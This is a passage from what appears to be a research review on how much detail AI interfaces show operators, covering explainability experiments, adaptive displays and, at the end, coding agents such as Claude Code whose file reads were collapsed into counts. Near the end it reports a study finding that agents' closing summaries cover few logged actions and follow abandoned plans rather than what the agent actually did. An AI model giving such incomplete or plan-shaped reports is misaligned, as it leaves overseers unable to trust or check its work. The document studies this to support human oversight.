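| Second | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to the US median | Less correction |
| Third | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| Fourth | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

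The second experiment ruled out unfamiliarity with New York prices as the cause. The third used another measure of reliance, weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate toward the model's prediction after seeing it, as a share of the distance between the two. A person who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between the two-input model with visible weights and the eight-input model with hidden ones.

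### Why visible weights may have distracted people from the error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two explanations. The numbers on the screen may have kept people from noticing that the apartment was odd. People who understood the model also guessed its inflated output accurately, and they may have used that guess as a starting point for the price.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and participants who saw the weights still corrected the model less, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved estimates and left no significant difference between participants who saw the weights and those who didn't, as one would expect if the weights had distracted people.

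The researchers call this information overload, but the fourth experiment used only the two-input model, so the extra information was only two weights and a fixed adjustment, which is very little to cause overload. It seems at least as likely that the formula drew attention to its two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and away from the number of bedrooms, which showed that something was wrong. The warning would have helped under either explanation.

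The result also depends on the order of the task. In the third experiment, people looked at each apartment and named a price before they saw the model, and showing the weights no longer did measurable harm. The researchers suggest asking professionals for their own prediction first. But in a pilot study, participants who saw the two weights and estimated each price just before seeing the model's began to give first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned the formula. People who use such a tool every day might do the same, which would make their first estimates a poor check on the model.

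They also suggest hiding the weights until the user asks for them, a simple form of progressive disclosure, but they did not test this. All four experiments used a single kind of model and only a few unusual apartments. The participants were all laypeople, and an experienced estate agent might well have noticed the bathrooms without help.

### Penalty scores in a shopping chatbot

Unlike a price formula, many internal scores have no units that people know. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) watched seven people in the UK use a chatbot that recommends laptops. A language model handles the conversation, while a separate program ranks the laptops by how far each one falls short of what the user wants.

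The "Why this ranking?" button opened a written explanation beside a radar chart, which plots each laptop's match on several attributes along spokes from a centre. Another click added a table of the exact penalties the program had calculated for each attribute. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the first author rated each problem from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical).

The ranking explanation was the most severe of the seven problems, rated 3, and affected four of the seven participants. One asked why the price penalty was 34%. Another wanted a high number to mean a good laptop and found that it "points me in the wrong direction". Schott and colleagues report that the radar chart did better because it showed how well a laptop matched rather than how badly it missed. However, its shapes were hard to read when three laptops overlapped, and one participant would have preferred a bar chart.

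Suppose the price penalty is the percentage by which a laptop exceeds the budget. With a budget of £600, a 34% penalty means the laptop costs £804. "£204 over your budget" gives the shopper the same information without a legend. The participant who asked about the 34% also said raw numbers would have been better. Placing the table two clicks away from the recommendations had not made it any easier to understand.

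Yet the penalties did help one participant notice a requirement that the chatbot had inferred from the conversation. A laptop had dropped in the ranking because of a storage requirement that the participant had never stated. A chart that left out this penalty would have been easier to read but less useful. Schott and colleagues propose listing the inferred requirements so that people can confirm or correct them.

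The ratings again reflected little of the trouble. Participants rated the task built around the explanation lowest for ease, but their satisfaction stayed high throughout, and six of the seven said they would use or try such a chatbot. The study had few participants and no alternative version to compare, so it can identify problems but cannot show how common they are or whether a better table would lead to better choices.

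### Simplifying too far also caused trouble

An older experiment with a music recommender suggests that designers should not simply keep explanations short. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation, either of which a designer can reduce. An explanation is complete if it covers everything the system does, and sound if everything in it is true of the system.

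The recommender found 15 listeners with tastes like the participant's, picked artists they listened to, and used 100 decision trees to predict which songs the participant would like. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a song is louder than a certain level. The most complete explanations showed all 15 listeners, the recommender's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process. The soundest explanations showed some of the actual trees, while the least sound replaced all 100 trees with a single test on one feature.

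Seventeen people without a computing background each used one of four combinations of soundness and completeness. The group with the fullest explanation had three of the four highest scores for understanding and trusted the explanations most. The researchers had expected the fullest explanation to overwhelm people, and medium soundness and medium completeness to be the best compromise. The medium group scored among the lowest, along with the group that saw the real trees but little else.

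Participants who saw complete but oversimplified explanations understood the choice of artists well but trusted the explanations least. One participant could not see why loudness was the only factor that kept appearing. The suspicion was correct, because the single test shown stood in for a more complicated process.

Soundness also had a drawback, as people who saw the real trees expressed doubts or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others (7.0 times against 3.3 on average). Each group had only four or five people, so these are observations rather than firm estimates. But *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) cites two other studies in which larger models were also sometimes easier to interpret.

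Even the fullest explanation showed only four of the 100 trees, along with how many of the 100 agreed. Kulesza and colleagues also measured understanding rather than decisions. The apartment experiments are consistent with their result about understanding, because people best understood the two-input formula, which was sound, complete and short. But that understanding did not help them notice when the formula was wrong.

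### Raw grades and disappointed students

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec ran an experiment on people being scored rather than on operators. The participants were 103 learners on an online course who graded one another's essays. Software adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders.

Each learner received one of three explanations. The shortest gave only the final grade. The next added a few sentences on how the software corrected for bias and accuracy. The fullest also showed the grades the learner's peers had given and how the software had adjusted them. Learners then rated the system's fairness and accuracy, their trust in their peers and their own understanding of the process. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

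| Explanation | Grade well below expectation | Grade close to expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Procedure added | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Procedure and individual grades added | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Here "well below" means more than two points below the grade learners had given their own essay. These learners trusted the system significantly less than the others did, both when they saw only the final grade and when they saw all the grades. There was no gap when the final grade came with only an explanation of the procedure. The statistical test supports the claim that the gap varied with the explanation (p = .035). Kizilcec does not report a direct test of the fall from 3.72 to 2.77, and both averages came from small groups.

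He suggests that the extra figures may have confused people, who reported less understanding with the fullest version than with the middle one, or that the individual grades may have drawn attention back to the disappointing result. The learners may also have been right to doubt their grades, because seeing three peers give an essay very different marks is a reason to doubt the total, however carefully it was adjusted. The experiment did not independently measure whether each grade was fair, so it cannot show which level of trust was best calibrated.

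### Data scientists explained away a fault that the chart showed

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested 11 data scientists who build prediction models for a living. The participants received a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per input, so its charts show the model itself. The other five used SHAP, a tool that calculates after the fact how much each input contributed to a more complex model's prediction.

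The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, because careless programmers sometimes fill in missing values this way. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at age 38, and the chart correctly showed the spike.

Only four of the 11 remarked on it, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. Kaur said in MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) that it was surprising to see people invent stories to justify oddities in the data.

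Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and machine learning practitioners. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and no less willing to put the model into use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready for use than not.

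People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, with less mental effort and more confidence. The two tools used different charts and different underlying models, so the survey can't show that people did better because the additive model's charts displayed the model directly.

### What a user can learn from an exact value

An exact value describes the model's calculation, but people easily read it as a description of the world. The eight-input price model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight. This weight made up for the overlap between the number of rooms and the number of bedrooms, and did not mean that buyers pay less for more rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants took the negative weight for a mistake. The spike at age 38 misled people in the same way, because it accurately described the model but not incomes.

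A list of weights also doesn't show what the model leaves out. The figure of $350,000 per bathroom is exact, but the user has to know that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom apartment. Readouts of a language model's internal state are even harder to interpret, because no short formula connects them to the output.

Exact scores had some benefit in the 2024 Australian vehicle experiment, where bar graphs of scores improved people's judgement of the advice overall, though they caught hardly any more of its errors. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) warn that isolated transparency measures for algorithmic scores can have considerable side effects, with consequences for automation bias and for feedback loops, in which a score influences the behaviour it is meant to measure. *From Opacity to Transparency* describes the effects of transparency in recruitment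 as still somewhat ambiguous, since it might reduce interviewees' stress but also encourage opportunism.

Exact weights may be most useful to people who examine a model before anyone relies on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments by looking for a fault in the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Participants, who had to price one apartment after another, got more help in the fourth experiment from a plain warning about bedrooms and bathrooms than from the formula. A company could therefore give the weights to the people who test a tool, and have them write the warnings that its operators will see.

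## Interfaces that vary the detail: on request, in stages or by a controller

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested hiding a price model's weights until the user asks for them, but did not test the idea. Other researchers have built displays that keep detail available without showing it all at once. Some let the operator choose what to open, some reveal detail in stages, and one uses software that estimates how much the operator trusts the system and adjusts the screen accordingly. Designers of these displays do not have to choose one amount of detail for everyone, but the operator or the software must then decide when detail is needed, and may decide wrongly.

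### Letting operators choose what to open

Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, compared two ways of reading an agent's reasoning. Operators either opened whichever parts they wanted (demand-driven transparency) or had to go through the explanation in a fixed order (sequential transparency). The team's earlier paper, in the proceedings of the 2018 OZCHI workshop *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, describes an experiment with 36 students at the University of Melbourne.

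The task resembled IMPACT, but the operator could also say that neither of the agent's two plans was suitable. Tabs on the screen led to three levels of explanation:

- the facts about the situation as the agent perceived them
- what the agent inferred from those facts, such as whether the weather would keep an aircraft from flying
- what the agent predicted, and how uncertain the predictions were

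| Measure (average) | On request | Fixed order | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.0% | 50.6% | .31 |
| Response time (apparently in seconds) | 55.5 | 65.0 | .04 |
| Usability rating | 2.23 | 2.13 | .25 |
| Trust rating | 4.04 | 3.66 | .01 |

Operators who chose what to open decided about 15% faster and trusted the agent more. The differences in accuracy and usability were not significant, although the OZCHI paper claims at one point that performance improved and the system was much easier to use. It also claims a lower workload but reports no workload ratings. The summary of the 2020 article claims only that trust improved while performance and usability stayed the same or "at times" improved.

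Accuracy was low with both versions. Operators were right only about half the time, compared with about a third for guessing among three answers. It is therefore hard to tell whether the higher trust is a good thing without knowing whether people accepted more good plans or more bad ones. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) records the operator's decision before and after the explanation. Doing the same here would show how often people give up a correct answer to follow wrong advice.

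Operators may have saved time by skipping explanations they did not need or by reading all of them in an order that suited them, but the paper does not report which tabs they opened. The experiment also had no version with everything on one screen, so it supports choice over a compulsory sequence but does not show that choice is better than a well-arranged full display.

### A mood meter that showed its reasons word by word

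People can choose what to open more easily if they already know what the system's explanations look like. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, found that people's expectations of a detailed explanation poorly predicted what they wanted after using it.

The researchers built a web page called the E-meter that estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. Its linear model gave a weight to each of the 600 words that best predicted mood in 6,249 diary-like entries. The 164 people who wrote the entries had rated their own moods. The estimates were rough, off by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

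Both versions used the same model. One showed only a gauge that filled and turned green as the whole text became more positive. The other also coloured each word as the user typed it, green for positive and orange or red for negative.

Springer and Whittaker recruited 100 people online and kept 74 after checking their written answers. Before using the system, participants watched both versions respond to Latin filler text. They expected the word-by-word version to be more accurate, by about a third of a point on the rating scale. They then used each version to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience.

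After use, the preference disappeared, with 37 people choosing the gauge alone for future use and 37 choosing the coloured words. Ratings of trust and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. Thirteen participants gave distraction as a reason for preferring the gauge, but workload on the NASA-TLX was practically the same for both versions (p = .95). The questionnaire may not have measured brief irritation, or people may have found the colours annoying without having to work harder.

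Some participants liked the gauge because they misunderstood it. Nearly a quarter of those who chose it believed that it took the context of their writing into account, but it only added up word weights. The coloured words made the model's mistakes visible. One participant had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", saw that the E-meter had marked it as unimportant, and could not overlook this.

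An even split in preference is therefore weak evidence against the fuller display. People who trust the gauge because they can't see its errors have less well calibrated trust than people who have seen the model overlook the word "isolated".

### From one button to several steps

In a second study, 12 students thought aloud while using the E-meter, and Springer and Whittaker analysed ten of the interviews. Half the students saw coloured words while they typed. The other half saw only the gauge until they had finished, then pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?"

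Several students wanted to see only the words that mattered most. Others objected to colours that were correct. For example, the model rated "I" as slightly negative because people in a low mood use it more, but students thought it should be neutral.

Four of the 12 thought that the gauge contradicted the words. They assumed that it compared the number of green words with the number of red ones, but the model gave some words far more weight than others. If, for example, "angry" counted −6 and four pleasant words counted +1 each, the total would be −2, and the gauge would lean negative although four of the five coloured words were green. One student worked this out after looking at the words for longer. Another asked whether clicking the button again would show more than the coloured words. On hearing that it would not, the student said they wanted "bullet points to tell me why it works the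 way it does".

That request suggested to Springer and Whittaker the use of progressive disclosure, in which an interface shows a summary first and adds detail in stages. The idea goes back to the Xerox Star and early word processors, which hid advanced controls so that beginners made fewer mistakes. For the E-meter, they proposed the following sequence:

1. Show the overall rating alone.
2. At the first press, add a sentence saying that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
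3. At the second press, show the few words that contributed most.
4. At later presses, show the remaining words, then how the researchers collected the data or a summary of the model.

They describe a similar sequence for a medical risk score. The clinician would first see the score with a short explanation, then the factors that contributed most, then similar patients, and finally a tool for editing a patient's details to see how the score changes.

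These are proposals based on interviews. The second study had only one button, and neither study compared the full sequence with another design. Muralidhar (2025), in *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, tried staged explanations with 30 people for a writing assistant and 50 for a diagnosis tool, and also interviewed eight doctors and eight medical students. The feedback favoured small, gradual explanations, and their order mattered. This feedback came from questionnaires and interviews, so it does not show that people made better decisions.

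Muralidhar also gives reasons to withhold some details altogether. Users who know too much about a system may manipulate it, and a diagnosis tool may put patients at risk by giving them very specific information about their illness. Neither reason applies well to an operator whose job is to supervise the system.

Springer and Whittaker suggest that first-time users may benefit from simplified feedback that hides possible errors. This is reasonable for a mood meter, where mistakes do little harm, but it is a poor fit for operators. An operator's first screen has to indicate that the system could be wrong, because an operator who sees no sign of uncertainty has little reason to ask for more detail.

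### A controller that estimates trust and workload

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) used software that estimated the operator's trust and workload from recent decisions and set how much to show next, without relying on the operator to ask.

Participants searched 15 buildings per mission in a simulation. Before each search, a robot surveyed the building and recommended heavy armour if it detected gunmen and light armour if it did not. Searching took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy. A person in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. Half the buildings contained gunmen. The robot was right 70% of the time, but participants did not know this figure.

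The low-transparency screen gave the robot's finding and its recommendation. The medium one added a bar showing how much danger the sensors had detected. The high one also showed seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could inspect for themselves.

Akash's team modelled the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a Markov decision process, a system moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state and the action taken, and each outcome carries a reward or penalty. "Partially observable" means the controller has no direct access to the state and has to infer it from evidence.

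| Part of the model | In this task |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Observation | Whether the person agreed with the robot, and how long they took to respond |
| Action | The recommendation, whether the robot's previous advice was right, and the level of transparency |
| Reward | Penalties for time lost through the armour decision and for time spent deciding |

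The controller could set only the transparency level. The other two parts of the action depended on the robot and the building, but the model had to include them because how people reacted depended on whether the advice was risky and whether the robot had just been wrong.

The researchers estimated the probabilities from missions by 196 people, each of whom completed one mission at each fixed level of transparency. They excluded 25 others for unusually slow responses. The effect of more detail depended on the person's state. Of the three displays, the one with thermal images was usually the most likely to move a person from high trust to low, presumably because people could see when the robot was wrong. When workload was already high, it was less likely to stay high with the medium display than with the low one. The researchers suggest that a recommendation alone left people unsure what to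 do.

### One update of the estimate

After each decision, the controller updates its belief, which is the probability it assigns to each hidden state. It first predicts how the state may have changed, then corrects the prediction using what the person did:

new belief in a state ∝ probability of the observed behaviour in that state × predicted probability of that state

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the results by their total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

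Suppose that the controller gives an 80% probability to high trust. The robot recommends light armour and the screen shows the thermal images. Suppose also that in this situation a person with high trust keeps it 70% of the time, and a person with low trust gains high trust 40% of the time. These three figures are invented. The predicted probability of high trust is:

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.64

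The person then rejects the recommendation. In the fitted model, people with high trust reject recommendations 2.13% of the time, and people with low trust reject them 99.71% of the time.

| Trust | Predicted probability | Chance of rejecting | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.64 | 0.0213 | 0.014 | 4% |
| Low | 0.36 | 0.9971 | 0.359 | 96% |

A single rejection lowers the estimated probability that trust is high from 64% to about 4%. If the person had agreed, it would have risen to more than 99%. The controller updates its workload estimate in the same way, using response time. Responses faster than about 1.2 seconds suggest low workload, and much slower ones suggest high workload.

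The large jump shows that "trust" in this model means little more than agreeing with the robot. An operator who studies the images and agrees because the robot is right counts as highly trusting, just like one who agrees without looking. Response time might separate the two, but the model uses a slow response only as a sign of workload. The controller can therefore fail to distinguish a careful operator from an overloaded one.

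### What the controller tries to achieve

The controller combines the two penalties using a weight, ζ (zeta), between 0 and 1:

total reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

The controller calculates the expected reward of each transparency level for each combination of hidden states, including the effect on later buildings, which count for progressively less. It then weights these values by the current estimated probability of each combination and chooses the level with the highest weighted average.

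The armour penalties show why the answer depends on ζ. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so the average penalty for accepting is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds. The penalty for heavy armour is always 7 seconds. A person who followed every recommendation would average 8 seconds per building, and one who never made a mistake would average 5. Better information can therefore save at most 2 seconds per building over always wearing heavy armour. In the fitted model, the average response takes 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload, so studying the images could easily use up that saving.

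| ζ | Weight of a second lost through the armour decision, relative to a second spent deciding | When the controller shows the thermal images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | Never |
| 0.91 | About 10 | When high trust is very probable |
| 0.95 | 19 | When high trust is very probable, and more often than at 0.91 |

A designer who cares only about total time would never show the images. In a real search, though, an injury is far worse than a 20-second delay, which is a good reason to choose a high ζ. A person has to set this weight by judging how much a mistake matters, because the calculation only finds the best display for a given weight.

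### The controller offered a compromise between speed and accuracy

Akash and colleagues tested the controller on two new groups recruited online, keeping 100 people in the first study and 97 in the second. Each person completed three missions in random order. The first study compared the controllers with ζ set to 0.50 and 0.95 against a screen that always showed the images. The second compared the controller with ζ set to 0.91 against fixed medium and fixed high transparency.

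Participants made the best armour decisions with the fixed high-transparency screen, which always showed the images, followed by the fixed medium and then the fixed low screen. They responded faster with the low and medium screens. The controllers' results fell between those of the low and high screens on both measures and moved closer to those of the high screen as ζ rose. With ζ at 0.91, participants made better decisions than with the medium screen but took longer.

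The controller let a designer choose a balance between speed and accuracy, but it did not beat the fixed screens on both measures at once. The statistical tests show that the displays differed overall, but not that the estimates of trust and workload produced the compromise. The researchers did not test two alternatives that might also have given results between those of the medium and high displays: switching between the two at random, or showing the images whenever the robot recommended light armour, the only advice that could get someone hurt.

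They acknowledge that trust and workload may affect each other, which the model does not account for. They also estimated the model's probabilities from missions in which transparency never changed, although the controller sometimes changed it rapidly from one building to the next. If a change removes the images, the operator may wonder whether the robot's camera has failed. The model also assumes that everyone reacts alike, but the E-meter users were evenly split over how much detail they wanted.

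### More proposals than tests

Recent work has mostly recommended adaptive displays without testing them. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), on autonomous ships, proposes adjusting the detail, timing and form of explanations to the risk and the operator's state. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) argues from theory that people's sense of control varies with fatigue, attention and the demands of the task, so the same explanation may help them at one moment and overload them at another.

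*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) reports an experiment on robots that share control with a person. It varied how much the robot showed of its estimate of what the person wanted. Showing the full set of probabilities did not consistently improve coordination or trust. The paper recommends making the robot's goal easy to read, and leaves displays that adapt to uncertainty, task complexity and the user's behaviour to future work.

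*Seeing to Think?*, another 2026 experiment, tested detail on request by comparing four ways for a chatbot to show its sources: a collapsible list, cards that appear when the pointer rests on a citation, a footer and a sidebar. It compared the other three with the collapsible list on seven ratings, including trust, usefulness and workload. Only one of these 21 comparisons was significant (the sidebar scored lower on usefulness), about as many as chance alone would produce. The ratings give little reason to prefer one layout, but they don't show whether people checked the sources equally often.

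### Details that operators would not think to open

The main objection to detail on request is that operators may not know which detail matters until they have seen it. An alert about high wind gives an IMPACT operator a reason to open the agent's assumptions about aircraft. But if the agent has assumed that a road is clear and no alert mentions the road, nothing prompts the operator to check. Opening a tab also takes time, which will usually seem wasted if the agent is usually right.

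The same problem arises with any collapsed panel, including the output that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code collapses. It is worst for operators who trust a system too much, since they see the least reason to ask for more detail. For them, the controller has an advantage over a button, because at higher values of ζ it shows the images when it estimates that the person is likely to agree anyway.

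An interface can also present information in a fixed order. The OZCHI paper says this gives all users the same knowledge and ensures that they see information that might change their decision. In the Melbourne experiment, it added about ten seconds to each decision. But people don't always use the information they are shown. In the 2024 Australian vehicle experiment, the screen showed the evidence of each error, yet participants rejected hardly any more of the wrong advice.

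The software can also draw attention to particular items. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) describes agents built around beliefs, desires and intentions. Their internal states are open to inspection, and they can flag specific states to the user. The paper checks the method mathematically on an example with unmanned aircraft. This shows that such flags can work in software, but not that operators respond well to them.

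As in the IMPACT experiments, though, an agent cannot flag an error caused by information it lacks.

Allied IMPACT, a later system for supervising more than a dozen vehicles, partly avoids this problem by recording which reports, assessments and tasks depend on one another. Wark and colleagues describe in the OZCHI proceedings how, when an intelligence report changes, the software follows these links to any vehicle whose task relied on it. The software notifies the operator that an explanation is ready, then presents it as a short narrated account with a map. It can shorten or extend the account based on a model of what the operator already knows and how busy they are. The paper reports no test with operators, but a notice that a vehicle's task depends on a changed report gives the operator a specific reason to open the explanation.

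### Choosing the moments in advance

A design team can also decide beforehand which steps an agent must explain. *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (Yocco, 2026) describes a method for this, called a Decision Node Audit, based on Yocco's work as a user-experience researcher. Engineers, designers and subject experts map every step the agent takes and mark the points where it makes a judgement instead of following a fixed rule. In a contract-review tool, converting a PDF to text follows rules, but deciding whether a paragraph is a liability clause requires a guess.

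The team then sorts the agent's actions by how much they matter and how easily someone can undo them.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Act, and leave a brief notice or log entry (renaming a file) | Ask for confirmation (archiving an email) |
| High impact | Act, notify the user and keep a record for review (sending a draft to a client) | Show the intended action and wait for permission (deleting a server) |

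This answers part of the objection, because an explanation appears when the consequences are serious, whether or not the user thinks to ask. The sorting still takes judgement. Two of Yocco's examples seem misplaced, since most people can easily retrieve an archived email, but a draft can't be taken back once a client has seen it.

One of Yocco's cases is an insurer, under the invented name Meridian, whose agent assessed damage claims. The software logged more than 50 events per claim, but customers saw only a message that it was calculating their claim's status and could not tell whether it had read the police report. The redesigned screen named three steps: assessing the photos, reviewing the report and checking the policy. It left out events such as a check on a backup server. Yocco reports that this restored customers' confidence, but gives no figures.

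Raising confidence is not enough reason to show a message to someone supervising the agent. The claims message "Comparing against 500 vehicle impact profiles" may reassure a customer whether or not the estimate is right, and it gives the reader nothing to check. The contract tool's message that a liability clause differed from the standard template is more useful because a lawyer can read the clause. It resembles IMPACT's notes about a particular uncertain input.

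Yocco finds missing explanations by asking people to think aloud while they watch the agent and noting each time they ask something like "Wait, why did it do that?" In a test of a medical scheduling assistant, people watched a still screen for four seconds and wondered whose calendar it was checking. This method takes little effort and finds moments of confusion, but users don't question a mistake that looks plausible. To test for details that users don't think to ask about, a team could add a few wrong actions to the session and see whether anyone notices.

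### Different records for users and investigators

Some of the 50 events that Meridian hid from its customers could still matter later, for instance to someone investigating why the agent had undervalued a hundred claims. IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, allows for this by treating transparency separately for different groups. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the standard defines measurable, testable levels of transparency for each of five stakeholder groups, including users and accident investigators.

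Developers can use the standard to specify the level that each group needs before they build a system, and assessors can use it to check which levels an existing system meets. For example, a ship's collision-avoidance system might need to give a short reason for a turn to its supervisor, who has seconds or minutes to read it, and a complete record of what the sensors detected in the minutes before a collision to an investigator, who may have months.

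If a system keeps a complete log, the live display does not have to show a detail just because someone may need it later. But the log does not help the operator at the moment of decision, and a company could point to its logs while leaving the screen almost empty. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a survey of 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy, found that current practice served the users worst. Testing the level of detail for each group separately would expose that gap, provided that operators are tested on the screen they actually work with.

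## Coding agents: full logs, short summaries and hidden steps

Coding agents can keep the complete log an investigator would want, but their operators usually see much less. A developer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug. The agent searches the project, reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and may delegate parts of the work to other agents, called subagents. When it stops, it writes a summary.

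The software that runs the agent and its tools, called the harness, can record every step. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) sets out a format for these logs that includes the prompts, the reasoning text, the agent's replies, and every tool call and its result. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of agent logs from the code-hosting site GitHub, has 75.6 million entries from 635,886 sessions, or about 119 per session. Few developers would read that much for each task they delegate, so the designer must decide what appears while the agent works, what stays hidden until the operator asks, and which actions need the operator's approval.

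### Claude Code replaced file names with a count

Claude Code runs in a text-only terminal window and used to list the names of the files it read. Version 2.1.20, which Anthropic released on 27 January 2026, shortened each group of reads by default to a line such as "Read 3 files". The operator could press a key to see more.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, explained the reason on the forum Hacker News. When the product launched, the agent could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. By early 2026, it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and its output could overwhelm a terminal. Cherny said users did not want to search "a sea of log output" for what mattered, such as edits. He described the new display as progressive disclosure. Anthropic's staff had used it for over a month, and he said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

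The developers who objected mostly wanted to notice early when the agent was making a mistake. One chief technology officer in the Hacker News discussion wanted to check in the first three seconds what the agent was reading, then switch to another task, because files containing the word "payment" might belong to unrelated parts of a business. Another developer had often used the file names to decide when to interrupt the agent and give it more context, which saved thousands of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Developers on GitHub also raised security, because a file name shows at once that the agent has opened something it shouldn't, such as a configuration file containing passwords.

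One user asked how knowing that the agent had read two files could ever help them redirect it. The count takes up a line of the screen but gives the operator nothing to check. File names would be more useful, because a developer who knows the project can often tell from them whether the agent is looking in the right place.

Neither side offered measurements. The objections came from people who cared enough to comment, and a preference among Anthropic's staff does not show that they noticed as many mistakes. Anthropic could test this by showing file names to a random half of users and measuring how soon each half interrupts a session that is going wrong.

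### Why verbose mode did not settle the argument

Cherny first suggested verbose mode, which showed the file names. But it also showed the agent's reasoning text, the full output of subagents and the output of hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. Developers replied that this was far too much.

He then changed verbose mode to show file names without the reasoning text or hook output, and promised to remove the full subagent output in the next release. This was close to what many users had asked for, but some still found it too verbose. The setting also kept its old name, and one user suggested that a new name would have confused fewer people. Others wanted the reasoning text back because it had helped them notice when the agent made a wrong assumption or skipped a step it had planned.

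A developer who uses a screen reader described a different problem. The software reads the terminal aloud line by line, so they cannot skim a long display for the useful part. They said the change left them to choose between "no information" and "all information". Progressive disclosure works well only if people can open the extra detail and quickly find what they need in it.

The missing file names need little space. An unofficial modification, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, adds them to the same line, as in "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)". If there are more than three files, it shows one name and the number of others.

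On 17 February, Anthropic began showing the current file or search pattern below the summary line while the agent was working on it. According to the modification's web page, these names disappear when the group collapses, so they help someone who watches the first few seconds more than someone who looks back later.

Claude Code still saved the details in session logs on the developer's computer. The software company Tessl describes a tool that reads these logs and reconstructs the file reads, edits, searches and subagents' work. The tool's creator built it as "a middle ground" because verbose mode printed too much in the terminal.

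### How much of the work a closing summary covers

A developer who returns after an hour may read only the agent's closing summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the logs in a collection of 5,851 real sessions, about 83% of them from Claude Code. A language model split each summary into claims. Fixed rules then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and the model did the matching where the rules failed.

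coverage = actions matched by at least one claim ÷ all actions in the log

On average, a summary covered 9.4% of the actions (median 5.1%). The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary contained four claims.

Those counts largely explain the low coverage. Four claims that each match at most one action can cover no more than 4 of 59 actions, or 7%. Under this rule, "I updated all the payment pages" would count as one action even if it described a dozen edits. Many omissions are also harmless, since a developer rarely needs to know about every search. The 9.4% figure therefore measures how brief the summaries are, but not how often they leave out something important.

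Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured what a reader could work out from the summary alone. The reader was a language model, which listed the types of action that the summary implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored its list against the log:

F1 = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions listed + actions in the log)

The average score was 0.20, which the paper describes as recovering about a fifth of the log, and the median was 0.14. But a short summary could be entirely accurate and still get a typical score, because a reader who correctly lists four actions from a log of 59 scores only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) = 0.13.

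In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, summaries left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions. An unusually short summary is therefore little use as a warning that the code may need changes.

The summaries also tended to follow the original plan even when the agent had not followed it. On average, agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps. The further a session departed from its plan, the more the order of actions in the summary resembled the plan instead of the log (a rank correlation of .55 across 2,327 sessions). This measure is coarse because each summary contained only about four claims, but it suggests that developers most need the log when the agent has departed from its plan.

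### A failed check on whether the claims were true

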